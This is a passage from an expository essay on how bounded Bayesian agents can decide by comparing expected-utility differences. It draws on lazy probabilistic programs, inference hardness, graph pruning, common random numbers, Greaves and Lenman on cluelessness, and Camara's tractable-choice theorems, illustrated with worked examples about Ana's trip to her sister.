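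Quantities that depend on everything are a problem too. The sampling method in *LazyHMC* requires the probability of the data to depend on only finitely many variables at almost every point. This rules out a function such as

f(x₁, x₂, …) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) arctan(xᵢ),

in which every variable contributes a little. Ana's total utility would have this form if she cared a little about each of an endless series of strangers. She could approximate a sum like f, because everything after the tenth term changes it by less than 0.002, but a lazy world model cannot give her the exact total. (To choose between two options she doesn't need the total.)

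### What an observation can do

So far, unread variables have been harmless because their probabilities add up to 1. An observation can break this. Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, describe a car that needs both fuel and a working battery to start. The two are independent, with an 80% chance of fuel and a 90% chance of a good battery. If the car fails to start, the chance that the battery is good falls to

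0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 9/14, or about 64%.

If a car doesn't start and you then discover that there is fuel in the tank, the probability that the tank is empty falls to zero. You can't learn anything about the battery from the fuel level until you know that the car didn't start.

This also affects what an intervention means after the fact. Suppose the car didn't start this morning, and we ask whether it would have started if someone had refuelled it last night. Wentworth's do() makes fresh random draws in each copy, so a copy with a full tank would start 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues get the correct answer, 64%, by running an actual and an imagined version of the morning with the same battery. They condition the actual version on the failure and fill the tank in the imagined one.

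An observation can make even the stranger in Mumbai relevant. Suppose Ana has gone by train, and a reliable friend who knows both people tells her only that exactly one of them is happy, meaning that either her sister is glad or the stranger is well, but not both. The probability that her sister is glad is now

0.75(1 − p) / (0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p).

This is 0.75 if p is 0.5, but 0.25 if p is 0.9. Ana now needs an opinion about the stranger to answer a question about her sister.

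Dash and colleagues show that lazy evaluation cannot handle infinitely many observations. In many probabilistic languages, an observation multiplies the run by a weight, and a weight of 0 rules the run out. In an infinite list, for example, the nth item could carry a weight of 0 if some chosen computer program halts at step n, and 1 otherwise. Even reading only the first item requires the product of all the weights, which is 0 if the program ever halts and 1 if it never does. No algorithm can compute this product for every program. Their language therefore allows lazy random draws but not lazy observations.

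Crăciun and colleagues don't regard this as a real limitation, because in any language an observation has to finish before it can be used. In their example, a walker wanders at random until he gets home or has covered a certain distance. He is then about 1.1 units from home, and we want to know where he started. The program describes an endless walk, but the observation uses only the part before he stops.

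### Why inference can be hard in a small model

Even with finitely many variables and one observation, working backwards can take far more computation than working forwards. A program can easily draw two whole numbers greater than 1 and multiply them. If we observe that the product is 82,717 and ask for the smaller number, the program has to solve the factoring problem from Schwarz's £100 bet. Lazy evaluation can't skip either number, because the product depends on both.

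Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which are probability models drawn as causal graphs like Ana's, is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists think none exists. For example, a couple planning a wedding might have thirty possible guests and a long list of rules such as "invite Bo, or invite Cy, or leave out Di". A fair coin decides whether to invite each guest, and S is "yes" if the resulting guest list satisfies every rule. The probability that S is "yes" is above zero exactly when some acceptable guest list exists. Exact inference would therefore settle whether one exists, which no known method can always do quickly when there are many guests and rules.

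An approximate answer is easier to get if there are no observations. We can run the program forwards many times and count how often S is "yes". About 18,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many variables the model has. The couple can't use this estimate to find out whether an acceptable list exists, because the true probability might be one in a billion, but an error of 0.01 is often small enough for other purposes.

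Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that once we have observations to account for, approximating a probability to within a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. For example, add a lottery that the couple wins with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, and suppose we learn that either S is "yes" or they won. If an acceptable guest list exists, the probability that S is "yes" was at least 2⁻³⁰ before we learned this, about a billion times the probability of winning, so S is now almost certainly "yes". If no such list exists, the probability that S is "yes" is exactly 0. Even an estimate that could be off by 0.4 would therefore be enough to determine whether an acceptable list exists. Counting runs would no longer work, because we could use only those that matched the observation, and we might need a billion runs to get the first one.

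These results concern the worst case, and laziness can still save a lot of work on ordinary problems. *Stochastic Lazy Knowledge Compilation for Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Bowers, Lew and colleagues, 2025) presents a lazy version of a leading method for exact inference. On a set of benchmarks, it was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

### Passing messages through the graph

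Inference takes little computation when each variable has few parents and the graph is a tree, meaning that only one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Ana's graph meets both conditions. Suppose her father, who uses the same model, knows that she drove, hears that her sister wasn't glad, and wants to know whether it rained.

He can start at G and work back. The news has a probability of 0.2 if Ana was on time and 0.7 if she was late. These two numbers are a message from G to T. Combining them with the chances of being on time by car gives a message from T to R:

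- if it rained, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35
- if it was dry, 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.225

Multiplying by the original probabilities of rain and dry weather gives 0.14 and 0.135, so the probability of rain rises from 0.4 to about 0.51. This procedure is called message passing, and here no message reaches M. On a tree, the total computation grows in proportion to the number of variables.

If the graph has loops, a message can return to where it started, and the same evidence can be counted twice. Exact methods avoid this by grouping variables into clusters that form a tree, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. The graph's treewidth measures how small that cluster can be. Wentworth's adder has loops inside each column, but only one carry passes between neighbouring columns, so its clusters stay small however many columns there are. In a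 square grid, the clusters grow with the grid's width. A 10-by-10 grid of yes/no variables needs tables with about 2¹⁰ entries, and a 100-by-100 grid needs about 2¹⁰⁰.

Latent variables can keep a graph simple. Suppose ten things about Ana's sister, such as her smile, her tone of voice and whether she offers tea, each depend on whether she is glad and are otherwise independent. If Ana's model includes gladness, it needs only 21 probabilities, and each clue sends one short message to the gladness node. Without that node, all ten clues are correlated, and a full table of their combinations needs 1,023 probabilities. This is part of why Wentworth and Lorell expect realistic agents to organise their models around latents.

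They also expect most messages to die out quickly. Seeing a bird fly past the office, for example, doesn't change their estimate of the price of gasoline. Influence does fade in many models. If Ana's sister is glad tomorrow with probability 0.8 if she is glad today and 0.3 if she isn't, knowing her mood today changes the forecast for tomorrow by 0.5 and the forecast ten days ahead by only 0.001. But in Pfeffer and colleagues' chain of exact copies, the influence never fades, and in the wedding example a single observation can depend on every guest. Whether messages stay local depends on the model and on what the agent observes.

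Wentworth and Lorell say it is an open problem exactly how a message-passing algorithm would work for large, complex models. Standard versions start from a complete list of variables, which is impossible to produce from a program that describes an infinite graph. Pfeffer and colleagues get a finite list by cutting the program off at a fixed depth, but the agent then has to decide how deep to go and whether important evidence lies just beyond the cut.

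## Comparing options by their differences

To choose between options, an agent only needs to know which one is best, not how good each one is. Wentworth and Lorell's *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of someone choosing between lamb karahi and a sisig burrito for lunch. The full expected utility of either meal would have to cover everything this person cares about, from their dad's collection of old milk bottles to tiny genetically engineered future dragons. But the choice of lunch won't change what they expect for the bottles or the dragons, so they can leave both out of the comparison.

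We can write the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. To choose between options a and b, an agent needs only the sign of E[u | do(a)] − E[u | do(b)].
2. Any term of the utility function that has the same expectation under both options cancels.
3. In most decisions, most terms are like this.
4. So the agent can choose without querying most of its world model.

The first premise is easy to miss, but it follows from the rule of maximising expected utility, since a is better than b exactly when the difference in their expected utilities is positive. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that we can estimate which of two acts has the higher expected value without estimating the total for each, which is a far more demanding task. She is replying to the philosopher Fred Feldman, who argued in 2006 that the comparison requires an estimate for each act.

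The second premise holds if utility is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. The expected utility of an option is then the sum of the expectations of its terms, and equal terms disappear when we subtract. Ana's utility has this form. (Cancellation can fail if utility multiplies variables together.)

The third premise, a claim about the decisions agents actually face, is much less certain. Wentworth and Lorell expect differences between options to fall to zero quickly as they spread through the model, but offer no proof or measurement.

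The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list. The agent must be able to tell that a term cancels without evaluating it, or the cancellation saves no computation. Ana can do this for the stranger in Mumbai because no arrow in her graph leads to him.

### Ana's answer

If Ana takes the train, her sister is glad with probability 0.75, as before. By car, Ana is on time with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.85, so her sister is glad with probability 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.725. The difference in expected utility between the train and the car is

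(7.5 + wp − 0.20) − (7.25 + wp) = 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05.

Ana should take the train. The stranger contributes wp to both totals, so she doesn't need to know w or p.

She doesn't need the two probabilities of gladness either. The train raises her chance of being on time by 0.05, from 0.85 to 0.9. Being on time raises the chance of gladness by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the train raises it by 0.025. Gladness is worth 10 units, so the train adds 0.25 units, and subtracting the fare of 0.20 leaves a net gain of 0.05. This method, difference evaluation, compares options by the difference in their expected utilities without computing either total. The brute-force method would have added 32 terms to get the same net gain.

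Ana's choice has no effect on the weather, but she still has to think about it. If the probability of rain is r, the train's lead over the car is

5 × (0.25r − 0.05) − 0.20 = 1.25r − 0.45.

The train is better than the car if r is above 0.36 and worse if r is below it. Ana's estimate of 0.4 is only just high enough to favor the train. A relevant variable is one whose value or distribution can change the difference between the options, so the action doesn't have to affect it. Suppose Ana also had a vegetable garden and gained 3 units from rain. The garden term would cancel, because she expects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units from it whichever way she travels. She would still need the probability of rain to work out how late the car might be.

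Relevance also depends on which options the agent is comparing. If Ana could stay at home and send the fare to a clinic in Mumbai, the stranger would matter when she compared this option with the train, but not when she compared the train with the car. When there are many options, she can compare each new one with the best so far.

Working with differences may help even when the options have no finite totals to compare. If Ana cared equally about an endless series of strangers, both of her expected utilities could be infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. If we subtract term by term, each stranger contributes zero and the train is still ahead by 0.05. This goes slightly beyond the standard rule, because it ranks options that have no finite expected utility.

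### Finding what to leave out from the graph

Decision analysts draw a problem like Ana's as an influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for decisions and for the terms of the utility function. Ross Shachter published an algorithm for solving these diagrams in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). Researchers have since worked out which parts of a graph an agent can delete before doing any arithmetic.

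One rule removes barren nodes. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Lin and Druzdzel, 1997) traces the idea to Shachter's paper. A node is barren if the agent hasn't observed it, the query isn't about it, and any descendants it has are also barren. Suppose Ana's sister smiles when she is glad, and someone may photograph the smile. If Ana has seen neither the smile nor the photograph and values neither, she can delete the photograph, which has no descendants, and then the smile, whose only descendant was the photograph.

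This is safe for the same reason that a lazy program can skip a random draw whose value is never used. Baker and Boult (1991) prove it in *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* by following the messages passed through the graph. An unobserved node with no children sends each of its parents a list of ones, and multiplying by these leaves the parent's probabilities unchanged.

The other rule removes variables that are d-separated from the query, which means that no open trail connects them to it. A trail is a path along the arrows, in either direction. It is open if two conditions hold:

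- wherever two arrows on the trail point into the same variable, the agent has observed that variable or one of its descendants
- the agent has observed no other variable on the trail

Because of the first condition, the car's failure to start linked its fuel to its battery, and the friend's message linked Ana's sister to the stranger.

Each rule can remove nodes that the other keeps. Suppose Ana wants only the probability of rain and has observed nothing. Her punctuality and her sister's gladness both depend on the rain, so they are not d-separated from it, but both are barren. Baker and Boult note that in such a case, removing barren nodes can shrink a huge network to a single node, while a method based only on independence would keep the whole network.

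*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) extends these rules to decisions. The agent first finds the terms of its utility that lie downstream of the decision, since only these can favour one option over another. For Ana, they are the gladness and the fare. The agent then works backwards from those terms to find what it needs to know about them. The paper describes this search as a ball bouncing through the graph. The ball starts at G and moves up to T, then from T to R. It doesn't pass through A, because Ana sets that variable herself. It also drops down to the smile, where it would bounce back if Ana had observed anything. She hasn't, so she doesn't need the smile's probabilities. The ball never reaches M. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so it is fast for a graph the agent can list but no use for an infinite one.

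An agent can also ignore some sources of information. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011), which studies decision makers who may forget what they knew earlier, calls a piece of information nonrequisite if it is d-separated from every utility term downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent will know when deciding. Ignoring nonrequisite information doesn't change the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. A weather forecast for Mumbai is nonrequisite for Ana, but a local forecast isn't, because it could lower the chance of rain below 0.36.

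Shachter ends with an example in which choosing a plan takes less knowledge than evaluating it. A decision maker designs an experiment and later takes an action, but will learn the true state of the world before acting, whatever the experiment shows. The design therefore affects only the cost. If the total value is the sum of cost and benefit, the decision maker can pick the best design without any probabilities for the state, and needs them only to calculate what the whole plan is worth.

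How much pruning saves depends on the graph. Lin and Druzdzel tested it on a medical network with 360 variables, using 50 cases that each had ten randomly chosen findings. Updating the entire network at once took 464 seconds on average. Updating it piece by piece, pruning whatever was irrelevant to each piece, took an average of 24 or 32 seconds depending on the version of the method, and still computed every probability in the network. When they asked only about chosen variables in several networks from a tutoring program, pruning was consistently orders of magnitude faster than updating everything. But on the tutoring networks that the standard method could handle, updating piece by piece was often slower. Lin and Druzdzel also warn that in a very densely connected network, every variable may be relevant to every other.

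The graph rules also don't depend on the probabilities. In another of Shachter's examples, someone wins a prize if two coins match, so both coins have arrows to the prize. If the coins are fair, seeing one of them doesn't change the chance of winning, but you can't tell this from the arrows alone. Pruning by the graph can therefore keep variables the agent doesn't need, though it never removes one the agent does need. It also keeps variables that the action barely affects. If Ana adds an arrow from her choice to air pollution and another from there to the stranger's health, M becomes part of the problem again, however weak the connection. New evidence can also bring variables back, so Baker and Boult suggest rerunning the pruning whenever new evidence arrives.

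### Using the same luck for both options

If a model is too complicated for exact calculation, Ana can simulate it. She runs the program many times for the train and many times for the car, and compares the average utilities. She will need fewer runs if she uses the same random draws for both options, so that each simulated train journey is paired with a car journey that has the same weather and the same stranger. To decide whether she is on time, she can draw one number between 0 and 1 for each pair and count each journey as on time if the number is below that option's probability of being on time. She can use the same method to decide whether her sister is glad.

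If X and Y are the utilities of two matched runs, then, as Ehrlichman and Henderson, in *Comparing Two Systems Using Gaussian Copulae*, write,

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y),

where the variance measures how much a quantity varies between runs and the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Shared draws usually make the covariance positive, so the difference varies less.

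Suppose the stranger being well is worth 10 units to Ana and has an even chance of happening. The variance of the difference is about 89 with separate draws. It falls to about 5.4 with shared draws, because only 5.5% of the matched pairs differ in whether her sister is glad. Ana would need about 142,000 pairs of runs with separate draws, or 8,700 with shared ones, to bring the standard error of her estimate down to 0.025, half of the train's lead. If her model contained a thousand such strangers, all independent, separate draws would require about 80 million pairs. Shared draws would still require 8,700, and the computer wouldn't have to draw the strangers at all, because their effects on utility would cancel within each pair.

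This technique, known as common random numbers, doesn't always help. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, observe that it works well on a broad range of models, but that researchers had proved an advantage for only a rather limited range. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with a typical inventory model in which shared draws made the covariance negative and the estimates worse. Similarly, giving an umbrella stall and an ice-cream stall the same simulated weather makes the difference in their takings vary more, because weather that is good for one is bad for the other.

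### How much an omission can cost

So far the omitted terms have cancelled exactly. Ana will also leave out terms that don't quite cancel, either because they seem too small to matter or because she doesn't think of them. We can limit how much utility she can lose by leaving them out.

Let D(a, b) be the true difference in expected utility between options a and b, and let C(a, b) be the difference that the agent computes after leaving some terms out. Suppose the omitted terms shift the difference between any two options by at most e, so that |D(a, b) − C(a, b)| ≤ e. The agent chooses the option a that comes out best in its own calculation. If b is the option that is really best, then C(b, a) ≤ 0, since otherwise the agent would have preferred b. Its regret is therefore

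D(b, a) ≤ C(b, a) + e ≤ e.

For example, suppose that train journeys tire Ana, which lowers her utility by 0.10 units, and that she forgets to include this. She calculates that the train is better by 0.05, but the car is actually better by 0.05. She takes the train and her regret is 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.10.

The same reasoning gives a tighter limit when the agent knows how far ahead its chosen option is. If the computed lead over the next-best option is m, regret is at most e − m, or zero if m is at least e. Ana's computed lead is 0.05, so an omission of up to 0.10 can cause a regret of at most 0.05, which is her actual regret. If her lead had been 0.30, she could have forgotten about the tiredness without losing anything.

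Omitted terms matter here only to the extent that they change the difference between the options. The stranger's wellbeing could be worth a million units to Ana and still contribute nothing to e. But if she estimated each option's total separately and could be wrong by up to 0.10 on each, the difference could be wrong by as much as 0.20.

The bound has two weaknesses. It applies to one decision at a time, and small regrets add up if the agent keeps making the same omission. If Ana visits her sister every week for a year and leaves out her tiredness every time, she loses 2.6 units. The agent also has to know something about e, which depends on terms it hasn't evaluated. For a yes/no variable worth w units, e is at most w times the amount by which the choice can change the variable's probability. Ana can often put a rough limit on this change without estimating the probability itself.

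### Effects that noise hides

Ana's choice might very slightly affect a stranger in Mumbai, through the air or through a long chain of delays and chance meetings. One common reason for ignoring such effects is that noise wipes them out. So many other things influence the stranger's day that nobody could detect the effect of Ana's journey.

But noise can hide an effect without making its expectation zero. Suppose a train journey adds to the smoke from a power station and lowers the expected wellbeing of each of a billion people by one billionth of a unit. If each person's wellbeing normally varies by about one unit from day to day, a study would need about four billion billion observations to detect the effect on an average person. The expected effects still add up to a loss of 1 unit, which is twenty times the train's lead of 0.05, so Ana should drive. She has to bound the sum of the billion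 terms before dropping them, even though each is tiny.

An effect can also fade in expectation, which does justify leaving out its distant part. In the model of her sister's moods, gladness on one day raised the chance of gladness the next day by 0.5, so the expected difference Ana makes halves each day. If she cares equally about every day, the train's advantage in gladness is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + …, which adds up to 0.5. The later days add as much as the day of the visit, which raises the train's lead from 0.05 to 0.30. If Ana stops counting after ten days, she leaves out only about 0.0005, which can't matter, by the regret bound.

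The total effect can grow even when each individual effect shrinks. If everyone whose mood changes affects three other people, each half as strongly as they were affected themselves, the total grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is almost 58 times its original size.

Greaves makes a related objection to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who in 1973 compared the remote consequences of an act to ripples on a pond, which soon die away. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they in turn delay others, until someone conceives a child at a slightly different moment. A different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does, and everything the other child would have done, is a consequence of the help. Most of these consequences matter more than whether one old lady crosses the road, and the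 number of people whose existence depends on the help grows with each generation.

Greaves argues that the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out closely enough. Suppose that each of n independent effects is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The expected total is zero, but the typical distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of n. It is about 80 for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. If 10,000 such effects separate Ana's options, the chance that the train turns out better is only about 50.4%.

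This doesn't change what Ana should do, because her regret depends on expected utility and the expected value of all these effects is zero. The train still has a lead of 0.05, but she can't be confident that the world will actually turn out better because she took it.

### When ignorance is a reason to drop a term

James Lenman used these unpredictable consequences to argue against consequentialism, the family of theories that includes act-utilitarianism, in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument. Acts that affect which people come to exist probably have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are like this, and so are a great many trivial ones, because they help to cause other acts of this kind. We can therefore foresee only a tiny part of the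 total consequences. If, as consequentialists hold, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we can tell that he did, consequentialism is false.

One reply in the handout is to count fewer things as consequences, since we often stop blaming an act for what follows once another person has freely intervened. The handout expresses doubt that this is in the spirit of consequentialism, because the reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. A more direct reply is to judge acts by their expected consequences, as Ana does. Lenman objects that a consequentialist could recommend this only because it produces the best actual results, which we supposedly can't know. The handout's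 answer is that there may be independent grounds for making expected consequences the standard of rightness.

Judging by expectation helps only if the unforeseeable effects have the same expectation under each option. Greaves argues that they often do. Let E be a distant event, such as the rise of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. There are countless stories in which helping the old lady leads to E and not helping her doesn't. Each has an exact counterpart in which the outcomes are swapped, and we have no reason to find one story more plausible than the other. If we give the two equal probability, E doesn't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

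This relies on a principle of indifference, which requires us to assign equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because it gives contradictory answers when we divide up the possibilities differently. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The probability of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

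Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true. If you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to flip it, any probability of heads other than one half seems arbitrary. Medical statistics also often start from an assumption of this kind, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for taking a doctor's advice. She admits that nobody has yet worked out the exact restrictions. The case for dropping distant effects doesn't need a general theory of those restrictions, because the paired stories leave little doubt about how to divide up the possibilities.

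The symmetry has to come from what the agent knows about the two options. An effect isn't symmetric just because it is unlikely or the agent hasn't thought about it. Suppose Ana has a cough, and taking the train creates a one-in-100,000 chance that she passes on an infection that causes a stranger a loss of 20,000 units. She would probably never hear about it, but driving alone carries no matching risk. The expected loss of 0.20 turns the train's lead of 0.05 into a deficit of 0.15. Greaves likewise counts an effect as foreseeable, however improbable it is, if the choice changes its probability in a definite direction.

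In other cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, the agent has good reasons on both sides and doesn't know how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The standard estimate of its effectiveness counts only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. Saving children also changes the size of the population, because they may have children themselves and because lower child mortality affects how many children people have. Greaves thinks these effects may well be larger than the benefit to the children saved, and that there are reasonable arguments that they are good and that they are bad. The arguments aren't symmetric, so indifference doesn't justify assuming that they cancel.

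The regret bound doesn't help much here either. Suppose the counted benefit of a donation is worth 1 unit more than keeping the money, and defensible estimates of the population effects run from −3 to +3. Ignoring these effects could then lead to a regret of up to 2. If the estimates ran only from −0.5 to +0.5, donating would be better under every estimate, and the donor could ignore the effects without settling the argument about population.

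Greaves considers representing the donor's uncertainty in the harder case by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Donating has the higher expected value under some functions in the set, and keeping the money does under others. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better under every function, so the donor may do either. On a restrictive rule, an act is forbidden if some alternative is better under at least one function, so both acts are forbidden. On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves also takes seriously the simpler view that a rational donor should settle on a single probability function and maximise expected value. Difference evaluation then works as before, but the donor can't drop the population term without first forming an opinion about it.

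*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The boundary between them can move as an agent learns more. For example, before Ana thought about her cough, the train's effects on strangers seemed as likely to be good as bad.

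## Which utility functions can be evaluated in parts

Ana could ignore the stranger in Mumbai because her utility is a sum, and his term in it is the same whichever way she travels. Other utility functions don't come apart so easily. Suppose her brother Ben cares only about money, and his utility is the square root of his total wealth:

u = √(x + S),

where S is his savings and x is whatever he gains today. Someone offers him a choice between 4 for certain and a coin flip that pays 0 or 10. The choice has no effect on his savings, but he can't decide without them:

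| Savings | Expected utility of a certain 4 | Expected utility of the coin flip | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 | the certain 4 |
| 100 | 10.20 | 10.24 | the coin flip |

The options are equally good if S is 2.25, and the coin flip is better if S is higher. Ben only needs to know whether his savings are above or below 2.25.

In symbols, an additively separable utility function has the form

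u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

with a separate function for each variable. There is a simple test for two variables. Take any two values a and b of the first and any two values c and d of the second. If utility is additively separable, then u(a, c) + u(b, d) = u(a, d) + u(b, c). Ben's utility fails the test. If x and S can each be 0 or 1, the left side is √0 + √2, or about 1.41, and the right side is √1 + √1 = 2.

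Ben's savings affect his choice only because he is comparing gambles. Between sure amounts, he would take the larger one however much he had in the bank. On sure amounts, √(x + S) gives the same ranking as x + S, which is additively separable. *Notes on separability* (2023) explains that any increasing transformation of an additively separable function represents the same choices, but the transformed function is no longer additively separable. With gambles, taking the square root changes which option has the higher expected utility, so we can't remove the square root without changing Ben's preferences.

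An agent can sometimes ignore a variable that its choice doesn't affect, even if utility isn't additively separable. If Ben's utility were −e^(−0.1(x + S)), his savings S would multiply the expected utility of both options by the same positive number, e^(−0.1S), which wouldn't change which option is better. The same is true if S is uncertain but independent of the gamble.

### Many decisions at once

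When Ben has only one choice to make, all he lacks is a number. His problem gets much harder if he has many choices and their results all go into the same square root. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions an agent can maximise in a reasonable time when it has many decisions to make.

In Camara's model, an agent faces n decisions, such as how much to buy of each product in a shop. Each decision has its own list of options, and the agent can combine options from different lists freely, which Camara calls a product menu. Every option is a lottery that pays between 0 and 1, and lotteries from different lists may depend on the same events. Forty decisions with two options each take only 80 entries to list, but they allow over a trillion combinations. The menu states the outcomes of every lottery in full, so the difficulty is in searching the combinations,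 not in inference.

Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function on every menu. He calls them tractable if an algorithm can make them in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This is a generous standard, since choices that took n¹⁰⁰ steps for a description of length n would count as tractable.

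If utility is additively separable, the agent can make each decision separately, which takes 80 evaluations in the example. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing. A utility function is symmetric if swapping the amounts in any two positions leaves utility unchanged. Utility from the incomes of different assets is usually symmetric, because a pound from one is as good as a pound from another. Camara proves (Theorem 1) that if P ≠ NP, an agent with a symmetric utility function can tractably maximise its expected value only if the function is additively separable. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no method is always fast on NP-hard problems, such as exact inference in Bayesian networks. Camara cites a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists in which 88% of respondents believed it.

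This is a severe restriction. An investor who cares only about her total income has a utility of the form f(x₁ + … + xₙ), which is additively separable only if f is a straight line, so she would have to be indifferent between receiving 5 for certain and a coin flip for 0 or 10. Any investor who dislikes risk, including Ben, therefore has a utility function that no tractable method can maximise on every product menu. This is true even of exponential utility, because the lotteries in a product menu can be correlated.

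### How a menu of bets can contain a hard problem

Camara proves the theorem by showing that a fast expected-utility maximiser could also solve a problem called MAX 2-SAT, for which a fast method exists only if P = NP. We can see how this works with the couple who were planning a wedding. Suppose that each of their rules now has two parts, and that they want to satisfy as many rules as possible:

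1. Invite Bo or invite Cy.
2. Leave out Bo or invite Di.
3. Leave out Cy or leave out Di.
4. Leave out Bo or leave out Cy.

To turn this into a menu, we offer an agent two tickets for each guest, marked "invite" and "leave out", and the agent must take one from each pair. We then draw one of the four rules at random, and each ticket pays 1 if its instruction satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent's utility is its largest single payout, as it might be for someone who wins several pieces of fruit but can eat only one before the rest spoil. The agent's expected utility is then the proportion of rules that its tickets satisfy, so choosing the best tickets means finding the best guest list.

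If the agent considers each guest separately, it will leave out Bo, because that satisfies two rules and inviting him satisfies only one. It will leave out Cy for the same reason, and it will be indifferent about Di. But leaving out both Bo and Cy breaks the first rule, so the expected utility is 0.75. Inviting Cy and leaving out the other two satisfies all four rules and gives an expected utility of 1. With three guests there are only eight lists to try, but with forty there are over a trillion.

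If utility were the sum of the payouts, considering each guest separately would be correct. But the sum counts a rule twice when both of its parts hold, so utility would no longer measure how many rules the guest list satisfies.

Camara shows that we can choose payouts to get around this for any symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable. For example, suppose utility is the square of total income. He splits each rule into three equally likely cases, one for each way of satisfying it: both parts hold, only the first does, or only the second does. A ticket that fits the case drawn pays √(2/3), or about 0.82, if that case is the one where both parts hold, and 1 if it is either of the other two. A rule contributes 14/9 to expected utility if the guest list satisfies it, whether through one part or both, and 6/9 if the list breaks it. The agent again does best by satisfying as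 many rules as it can.

The theorem applies to an agent that has to choose optimally on every product menu, however long, so it does not imply that any single choice is hard. If Ben knows his savings, he can compare a guaranteed 4 with a coin flip in a few steps. Camara notes that a menu of three lotteries is easy even without additive separability, if utility is easy to compute, because the agent can evaluate all three. An agent could also memorise the right answers for any fixed, finite collection of menus.

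An agent can therefore avoid the search by holding its other decisions fixed and evaluating only the current one. It still needs to know the relevant facts about those other decisions, as Ben needs to know S. It may also miss improvements that require changing two decisions together. For example, someone who considers buying a left glove and a right glove separately may see no reason to buy either.

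### Decisions that interact through a few others

Most things people buy are not interchangeable, so people's utility over them isn't symmetric. Camara gives the example of someone choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. How much she likes sunscreen may have nothing to do with how much she likes coats. But if the shops run out of sunscreen, she may decide to live somewhere colder, and then she will want a coat.

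She can deal with this by planning her purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then comparing the cities. With two cities and 30 products that she can either buy or leave, there are about 2.1 billion combinations, but she needs only 120 evaluations of single products and one comparison of the cities. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. The agent goes through its decisions in some order and works out the best option for each as a function of the few open decisions that affect that choice.

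Camara uses a graph to describe how much interaction between decisions an agent can handle. The graph has one node for each decision, and it connects decisions i and j unless we can write utility as the sum of a function that does not depend on xᵢ and a function that does not depend on xⱼ. In the example above, each product is connected only to the location.

We can simplify such a graph by deleting nodes and merging connected ones. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of nodes, all connected to each other, that we can produce this way. For the location example it is 2, however many products there are. For a shopper who considers cereal, milk and jam together, apples and oranges together, and so on, it is the size of her largest group, here 3. (*Separable choices* (2025) shows that when one set of decisions is separable from the rest, a larger or smaller set may not be.) A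 utility function is Hadwiger separable if the Hadwiger number of its graph grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

Theorem 2 states that an agent whose choices are rational and tractable maximises a Hadwiger separable utility function. The theorem relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, roughly that problems like the wedding list take exponential time even for an algorithm given some help prepared in advance for each problem size. In the symmetric case, either no decisions are connected or all of them are, so Hadwiger separability reduces to additive separability.

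Theorem 3 is the converse: if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to compute, then dynamic choice bracketing can tractably maximise its expected value on product menus. This is clearly right for the location example and for small groups of products, but it seems too strong in general. Suppose 10,000 decisions are arranged in a 100-by-100 grid, and each interacts only with its neighbours. We can draw the grid without crossing lines, so its Hadwiger number is at most 4. But its treewidth is 100, so whatever order the agent follows, it must at some point plan for every combination of about 100 open decisions. A small treewidth is a safer condition, and it also keeps exact inference manageable.

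### Giving up exact maximisation

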